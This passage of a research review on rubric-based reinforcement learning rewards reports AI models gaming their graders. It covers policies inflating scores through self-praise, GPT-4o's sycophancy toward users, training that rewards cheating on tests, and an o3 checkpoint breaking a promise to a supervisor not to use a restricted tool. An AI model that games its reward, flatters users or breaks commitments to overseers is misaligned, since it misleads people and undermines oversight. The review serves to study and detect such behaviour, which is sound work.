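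Self-praise took longest to emerge and did the most damage. Clean training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A developer who checked only the first few hundred steps would have found nothing wrong. The result supports Moonshot's decision to give Kimi K2's critic a rule about answers that explain their own merits. But the planted bonus was large, and a real judge's bias toward self-praise may be much smaller.

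Wang and colleagues also tested whether they could detect the hacking from training logs containing only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores. An agent that compared early answers with late ones found the onset in all six runs, with errors totaling 120 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A single answer with a little self-praise looks harmless, and the problem becomes clear only when such answers become more common.

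### Stopping early and dropping criteria

The weak-judge medical policy peaked on HealthBench at step 200, so its developer could have stopped training there. But the training judge's score was still rising near the end, so it gave no reason to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need a panel. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy absorbs the criteria, the two probabilities converge. Under the weak judge, they stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

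This test also suggests that the policy trained by the weak judge had learned little. The untrained model earned a panel score of 0.75 with the medical rubrics in its prompt, while the trained policy never scored above 0.38 without them.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, change the reward instead. At every training step, they randomly leave out some of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and score all the answers to a prompt on the rest. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time.

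Suppose one answer is 5 points ahead of its group's average because of a single criterion, and another is 5 points ahead because of five criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads shrink to 2.5 points on average. But the variance is 6.25 for the first answer and 1.25 for the second, so the first answer's signal is noisier. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

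They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded them on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. The table gives Claude's average scores for steps 400 to 600, late in training.

| Policy size | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout | 30% | 50% | ResearchQA: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
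| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. Dropout changed the peaks little. Without it, the same policy peaked at 31.2 on HealthBench-Hard and 67.5 on ResearchQA, above its scores late in training with dropout, so a developer who could recognise the peak would have done better to stop there. Dropout mainly helps developers who can't recognise the peak, and checking with Claude costs at least twenty times as much per token as using the training judge.

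The medical gains may be due to chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout, which the researchers trained twice on the medical data. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Several of the gains on ResearchQA are larger than the gap between these two runs.

Dropping criteria independently has little effect on near-duplicates. If three criteria reward clear writing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which they report added 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 comes from the repeated medical setting, where they compared the later run of each method. Ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier runs, by 26.2 to 25.1.

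They also tested POW3R, Tyagi and colleagues' method for shifting weight towards criteria on which answers differ. It scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 28.2 with unchanged weights. Concentrating the reward on fewer criteria might make them easier to exploit, but this was one run of a simplified version, and the difference is small.

Dropout can't help with omissions, because if a rubric has no criterion for brevity, no random part of it will have one. These experiments also don't measure omissions, because Claude graded the answers with the benchmarks' own rubrics.

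### Adding and repairing criteria

To correct an omission in a rubric, someone has to change its text or add another reward. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta added criteria to discourage reward hacking when training a model to follow complex instructions. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the model had been producing stray artefacts and long evaluations of its own work that fooled the judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues describe the additions as a fixed set of negative criteria that penalise known failures.

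Meta's full method improved Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 percentage points on AdvancedIF, a test with more than 1,600 expert-written prompts. That gain can't be attributed to the added criteria alone, because the method also includes a trained rubric writer and a judge fine-tuned on human verdicts. He et al. report that separate tests support each component. Fixed criteria of this kind work only against tricks that someone has already noticed.

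*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. One model writes an answer that is meant to pass every criterion despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

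For example, one rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the system adds a criterion about location.

Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best alternative. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The improvement didn't come from much longer rubrics, since the average went from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one group of tests.

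Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user prompts. RubricArmor's rubrics led to the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. "Indirect" is fair because, unlike Scale AI, they didn't track the gap between the training judge and a stronger panel.

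Even after the system adds a criterion about the continent in the Paris example, the next answer could name the wrong river. A general criterion against false statements would cover both errors, but then the judge has to know what is true, and any mistake it makes can give an answer credit it hasn't earned.

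## Do training outcomes show what was rewarded?

Developers sometimes learn what they rewarded from an odd habit in the finished model. OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes one such case in unusual detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, and the company eventually traced the habit to one of its rewards.

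### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked the company to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

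GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in mentions of creatures, and a second analysis traced many of them to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a per-response rate about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, could explain some of this without any fault in training. The parts that OpenAI published describe an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension through playful language, and a model following them might write about goblins. But the words had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

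OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training the words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it.

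OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop can spread such a habit further. Developers reuse some of a model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. If the rewarded rollouts contain goblins, the next model sees goblins in its examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

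In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction, which forbids any talk of goblins, pigeons or other creatures that isn't clearly relevant to the user's request.

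In this case, investigators noticed the behaviour first and then used the assigned scores to find its cause. An outsider with enough ChatGPT transcripts could have noticed the rise, and perhaps its concentration in one personality, but would have needed the training records to identify the reward responsible.

Readers still can't compare that reward with its text, because OpenAI publishes the system prompt but not the wording of the reward. It also doesn't specify whether a judge applied a rubric or a reward model produced the score. A criterion may have asked for whimsical imagery, or it may have asked only for playfulness and the judge gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins. There may also have been no written criteria at all.

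The scores also don't show whether the reward favoured creature metaphors themselves or the playfulness of the answers containing them. OpenAI writes that it gave particularly high rewards to these metaphors, but answers with goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. One could separate the two effects by removing the goblin from an answer, leaving the rest unchanged and scoring it again. The post doesn't describe such a test, and it doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage.

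### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

A year earlier, OpenAI had faced a similar but more serious problem. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause.

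The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also pushed the model toward sycophancy.

This can happen without any change to the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the developer adds the feedback at half weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.05. At full weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.1.

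OpenAI's stated standards would have led readers to the wrong prediction here. The Model Spec, its public description of intended model behaviour, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and a thumbs-up has no written criteria. Testing the trained model before launch didn't reveal much either. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

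The diagnosis is also less certain than the one for the goblins. OpenAI reports no comparison of scores for flattering and candid answers, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. Although OpenAI knew which changes it had made, it could say only which ones may have contributed.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

There is nevertheless a mathematical argument that behaviour reveals reward, and under its assumptions the result is exact. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it to train models without a separate reward model. They start from the usual objective in RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model:

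E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model (usually the policy before reinforcement learning), and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

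Now define a new policy that multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. With this definition, the objective for one prompt becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π = π*. Taking logarithms of the definition then gives the reward in terms of the two models:

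r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers.

Suppose a habit appears in 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt and in 4% of the trained model's, with β = 0.1. To keep things simple, let all the answers with the habit earn one reward and all the answers without it another. The odds of the habit rise from 0.01/0.99 to 0.04/0.96, which is a factor of 4.125, so the difference in reward is

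0.1 × ln 4.125 ≈ 0.14

On the nine-point rubric for the question about a new medicine, 0.14 is a little more than the one point for a short list. An outsider who knew β and could sample from both models would have learned roughly how much reward the habit earned, without seeing a rubric or a training log.

But that figure is a difference in total reward, and the habit itself may have earned nothing. Suppose a fifth of the reference model's answers are playful, and one in twenty of those mentions a goblin. No other answers mention goblins, so they appear in 1% of all answers. Playful answers earn 0.28 more reward than others, and mentioning a goblin adds nothing. At the optimum, about 80% of answers are playful, one in twenty of those still mentions a goblin, and goblins appear in 4% of all answers. The formula correctly shows that answers with goblins earned 0.14 more on its scale than answers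 without them, but the difference comes entirely from playfulness and is not evidence that the developer rewarded goblins.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turns the formula into an auditing method. The method samples answers from a model before and after RLHF, then trains a network to pick the one post-RLHF answer out of a set of pre-RLHF answers. The network's score for an answer is the reconstructed reward. In tests where the true rewards were known, the reconstructed rewards correlated with them at 0.89 or higher, and policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won about half of their comparisons with the original policies.

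These are good results for a method that needs no training records. But a correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variation in reward unexplained, so the method could easily miss a rare preference, such as one for goblins. It also needs a few examples of hacked answers to identify which parts of the reconstructed reward reflect hacking, so someone must already have noticed the problem.

### How real training breaks the assumptions

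The calculation assumes that training reached the optimum, that one fixed reward and one known penalty applied throughout, and that the tester uses the same kind of prompts the developer used. In ordinary practice, none of these assumptions holds.

The inferred reward difference is proportional to β, which developers rarely publish for production models. The same rise from 1% to 4% implies a difference of 0.014 if β is 0.01, and 1.4 if β is 1. Some versions of GRPO have no penalty. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) omits it from the objective, and with β = 0, the formula gives a reward difference of zero for any habit.

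GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so no amount of behavioural evidence could show how large the rewards were. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO? (2025)* finds that the policy GRPO would settle on follows a different rule from the policy RLHF produces. GRPO would follow something like the RLHF rule only if the developer removed the division and also changed the form of the penalty.

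Training also tends to stop long before the policy reaches an optimum, so the reward inferred from the policy's behaviour looks smaller than it was. If the rubric changed during training, as in several of the methods described earlier, there is no single reward to recover. Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning changes the behaviour again without using a reward.

The goblins show how the formula can mislead when the prompts differ. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so the habit in ordinary conversations came from training on something else. If the habit had risen from 1% to 4% in ordinary conversations, the formula would still assign goblins a reward of 0.14 there.

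### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour is an old problem in machine learning called inverse reinforcement learning. Its central difficulty is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling (2018)* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero for everything, which is consistent with any behaviour because no action is better than any other.

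A KL penalty rules out that solution, because a policy that could not increase its reward would have stayed at the reference model. Some ambiguity remains because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, two rewards lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, if a developer gave every answer about tax law an extra half point, the optimal policy would not change. This ambiguity is fairly harmless for a reader interested in values, because the preferences between answers to the same prompt stay the same.

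Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a more hopeful result for a related setting, in which the objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour. They show that observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant. A developer could approximate this by training several policies on one reward under different conditions, but outsiders usually get only one released model.

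They also have to assume some rule that connects reward to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how far the real rule can differ from the assumed one before the inferences go wrong. Applying the RLHF formula to a model trained with GRPO, for example, means assuming the wrong rule.

Even knowing the exact reward for every answer wouldn't determine the criteria. Suppose that in training, every answer that warned of a side effect also advised seeing a doctor, and no other answer did either. A rubric with three points for the warning and a rubric with three points for the advice would have assigned identical rewards. The policy could have learned either habit, or both. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known video game example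 in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right.

Errors in the reward scores can also be hard to detect from the training outcome alone. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in training on tasks with checkable answers. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%.

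Other faults don't show in training outcomes because the policy never does what would earn the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled study in which researchers made a checker accept wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Two of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted also failed to take hold. So if a model lacks a habit, that is weak evidence that training didn't reward it.

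### Random rewards that improved maths scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) present surprising evidence against inferring rewards from training outcomes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse substitutes. One rewarded any answer in the required format, another rewarded only answers that matched a known wrong answer, and a third was given at random.

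| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Chosen wrong answers | +24.1 |
| Coin toss | +21.4 |
| Correct format | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced a gain almost three quarters as large as the 29.1 points gained by rewarding correct answers. A developer who saw only the 29.1-point gain would naturally credit it to the reward for correct answers.

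Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% or more. If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points. Either code helped more on the questions where the model newly used it, or something else also improved.

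Random rewards can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explain this by pointing to GRPO's cap on how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability. With a typical cap of 20%, the incentive to raise a token's probability stops at 0.6 for a token starting at 0.5 and at 0.012 for one starting at 0.01, so likely tokens have more room to grow.

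Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. They derive a bound on the effect of the cap and conclude that it gives no meaningful learning signal, though it makes the policy more predictable. They argue that random rewards do less damage to strong models because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues emphasise the choice of algorithm. In their experiments, random rewards left performance flat under two simpler methods but could raise or lower it considerably under PPO and GRPO.

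Another explanation is that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* reports that when the model was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, which couldn't have been in its earlier data, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. The original results partly fit this explanation, since the substitutes changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition held after the model's training data ended. But Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't be the whole explanation.

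An experiment from autumn 2026 isolates the role of the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after some training on more focused data. They collected answers to synthetic maths problems from each checkpoint, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, with sixteen runs per combination.

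| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, this difference depends almost entirely on the run that reached 80%, because the other fifteen runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. The difference with the later checkpoint's answers depends much less on single runs. Without each checkpoint's best run, the later checkpoint would still gain about 11.7 points on average and the earlier one about 2.3.

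In a further test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. A later checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but never exceeded 23% when they didn't. The prompt alone can therefore produce some of the improvement that an observer might attribute to the reward.

Researchers still dispute the cause of these gains. All of this work concerns maths, where the test score is a single number, so it applies only indirectly to rubrics. If a model's medical answers improve after training on a rubric, some of the improvement might have happened with any rubric, or with none. To find out, a developer can also train the same model on the same prompts with shuffled scores, repeat each run several times, and attribute to the rubric only the difference between the results with real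 and shuffled scores.

### The same reward under a different prompt

What a model learns from a rewarded answer also depends on the instructions in the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour and put explicit requests for that behaviour in the prompts. For example, to keep a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, they instructed it to write code that works only on the given test cases. In four settings, models trained this way picked up less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skills.

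A plausible explanation is that training changes a model little when the model would have given the answer anyway. If the prompt asks for cheating, a model that cheats is following instructions. This fits another of the paper's findings, that a prompt protects better if it draws out more of the bad behaviour before training.

Wichers and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward. For reinforcement learning, Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In that study, models trained on overt reward hacking also behaved worse in unrelated situations, and inoculation prompts partly prevented this. Højmark and colleagues add that other researchers have found undesirable effects even with such prompts.

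The framing of training prompts therefore makes it risky to infer what was rewarded from the finished model's good conduct. A model that never cheats on tests may have received many of its rewards for cheating, under prompts that permitted it.

### What the model expects the grader to reward

A policy may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's intentions, so no test of ordinary behaviour can distinguish them.

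The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version the grader rewards a feature f and the developer wants its opposite, and in the other the preferences are swapped. For neutral tests, f was a point of coding style, such as one way of writing a loop instead of another. They then measured how often each copy produced f:

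grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the developer prefers it

The gap would be 1 if a model followed the grader completely and −1 if it followed the developer completely. The contrast matters because a single set of documents could make a feature more common just by mentioning it often.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. The average gap on coding style grew during training. They also used a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then can't finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%.

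To validate the measure, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested it on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and on a copy that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The gap on one coding feature was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for the hacking one. Their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a much smaller change for a reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had internalized reward hacking less.

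The o3 figures describe intermediate checkpoints, not the model OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions reduced the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises.

But the two copies of the late checkpoint had the same reward history, and their behaviour still differed by 78 percentage points because of documents they were given afterwards. Someone who tested only the copy that broke its promise 9% of the time could easily conclude that the o3 run had rewarded honesty.

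## Can a rubric be recovered from the rewards themselves?

A finished model is poor evidence of what its training rewarded, but a developer can also have the reward model score any number of answers, then search for a written standard that reproduces those scores. This is most useful for reward models trained on human choices, because they have no written standard to read. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with a method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization).

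### How ARGO searches for a text

ARGO compares a reward model with a judge that has a candidate rubric in its prompt. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the reward model's scores imply a probability that y₁ is better. In the usual formula this depends only on the difference between the scores, and a difference of 1.39 means 80%. The judge, a fixed reasoning model, considers the same two answers and gives its own probability. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises

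E[KL(rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric))]

Here rm and llm are the two probabilities, and E is the average over all the pairs. If the reward model gives 80% and the judge gives 60%, the KL divergence is 0.09. If the judge gives 30% instead, it is 0.53. The divergence is also high, at 0.51, when the judge gives 90% and the reward model gives 50%, so a rubric scores worse if it leads the judge to strong preferences on pairs where the reward model is near 50%.

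The search itself uses reinforcement learning, with a language model as the policy and candidate rubrics as its rollouts. The model writes a batch of rubrics, choosing the criteria and scoring scheme for each. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric's score is its average agreement with the reward model. An update then makes the model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics. After a review of the round's attempts, the prompt for the next round is rewritten to include notes on what worked.

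### What the recovered rubrics contained

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One had learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The table compares excerpts from high-scoring rubrics for each.

| | General users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Relevance and directness | The exact answer requested, with minimal extras |
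| Accuracy | Fourth of eight criteria | Second of six criteria |
| Missing information | Penalises refusing to guess when the user invites speculation | Prefers one targeted question to a guess |
| Unrequested suggestions | Rewards them when appropriate | Penalises menus of options |
| User's premise | Prefers accepting it to questioning it | Not covered in the excerpts |

The general users' rubric describes concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on this reward could produce a model that confidently delivers what the user asked for but hallucinates more. They also see a risk of the kind of flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o.

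The two populations saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't come only from their preferences, as Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge. If the experts saw more answers that falsely claimed to have sent an email, their rubric would be more likely to mention such claims, whatever general users think of them. The phrase about inaccuracies is also ambiguous, because the users may have forgiven small errors or failed to notice them.

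Another test used a reward model trained on people's aesthetic comparisons of web pages. The recovered rubric gave the most weight to content quality, visual layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model scored the better-looking page higher even though its buttons were broken. That is expected given its training data, but it matters if a developer uses the reward model to train another model to design web pages.

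The prominence of content quality is harder to explain, because the pages in each pair had the same content. Perhaps the layout affected how good the content seemed, or the rubric writer included the item because rubrics for web pages usually have one. A recovered rubric can therefore contain items that did little to determine the scores.

### How well the text fits

For the general users, a judge with a rubric fitted to the reward model's labels was right on about 76% of held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for a rubric fitted to the users' raw choices and 50% for guessing. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths over noise in individual choices and so gives the search a cleaner target. They don't say whether they tested both rubrics against the same labels. If they tested the second rubric against raw choices, noise in those choices would have limited its score however good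 it was.

In *CoVal*, a related project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. They asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank chatbot answers to contested questions and to write or rate criteria for a good answer. On new answers, scores based on these criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, but matched the crowd's combined ordering on about 75% of pairs. The two projects used different data, so the similar figures may be a coincidence, but averaging over people would produce such a gap in both.

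The 76% is also hard to interpret because Sodhi and colleagues don't discuss how often the judge would agree with the reward model without any rubric. Most language models already prefer relevant, accurate answers. If the judge agreed on 70% of pairs without the rubric, the rubric would account for only six percentage points.

The rubrics also changed in form during the 1,000-step search on the experts' reward model. In the first 200 steps, they relied on gates and caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for an answer with invented references. Percentage weights appeared over the next 400 steps, including 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. After step 600, most of the gates and weights disappeared, leaving the weighing to the judge.

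Accuracy rose as this happened. Sodhi and colleagues attribute the rise to simpler scoring, since judges easily misapply gates, but other parts of the rubrics changed at the same time, so simpler scoring may not be the whole cause. The change also made the rubrics less informative. A rubric from step 400 reproduces the scores less well but shows more about how much accuracy the reward model gives up for relevance.

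### Extracting principles and features from choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, had already worked from people's choices instead of a reward model's scores, reversing the procedure of Constitutional AI. Their method looks for a constitution c of at most n principles that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

where p_o are the original choices and p_M(c) are the choices of a model M that has read the constitution. A language model looks at each pair and suggests principles that would explain the choice. A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the method keeps those that are most often right.

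Findeis and colleagues ran a control to separate the constitution's effect from the judge model's existing preferences. They took human choices from AlpacaEval and reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels on 27% of pairs without a constitution and on 66% with a recovered one. The improvement must come from the constitution, because GPT-4o usually favored the original labels without it. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance.

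*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) recovered a list of features instead of a set of instructions. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes data as a few active features from a longer list. The network had 32 features for the differences between two answers, with about four active for any pair. For each feature, GPT-5 examined five pairs in which the feature was strong and described the difference in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

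On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who trains on both datasets, as many do, therefore rewards and penalises refusals, and a single rubric recovered from the combined data might describe a compromise that neither group of raters prefers.

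Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, no method can tell from the choices whether people value politeness.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds similar features into the reward model, where they help produce the score. GPT-4o then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. One feature corresponds to privacy, respect and responsible communication. These features are tied to the score more directly than a rubric fitted afterwards, but a short label can still describe a feature badly.

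### Why a good fit isn't an explanation

A recovered rubric describes a pattern in the scores. A language model proposed the wording of the rule that a deliverable should win despite minor inaccuracies, and that wording was kept because rubrics containing it predicted the reward model's preferences well. Nobody at OpenAI decided on this rule, and the general users never wrote it.

Other wordings of a rubric might have predicted the rewards equally well. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically, so either reason fits the choice. People rule out the alphabet because they know what students care about. A language model can draw on similar knowledge when it proposes criteria, so recovered rubrics tend to sound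 sensible. But a reward model may have learned something as arbitrary as alphabetical order, and a search that favours sensible reasons could miss it.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answers favoured by a recovered text depend on how it is applied. They used six language models to extract principles from three sets of human choices, then compared two ways of applying them. In one, a judge read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, a model applied each principle separately and a program counted the votes. With an improved extraction method, the judge reproduced 65.5% of the human choices and the vote count 64.6%. The two methods agreed with each other on only 78.4% of pairs, even though they used the same principles and were almost equally accurate.

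Different models also applied the principles differently. When two models both marked a principle as relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. A single model gave the same result on a second run 80.5% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. A rubric that ARGO recovers is likewise fitted to one judge, and another judge using the same text might reproduce the reward model less well.

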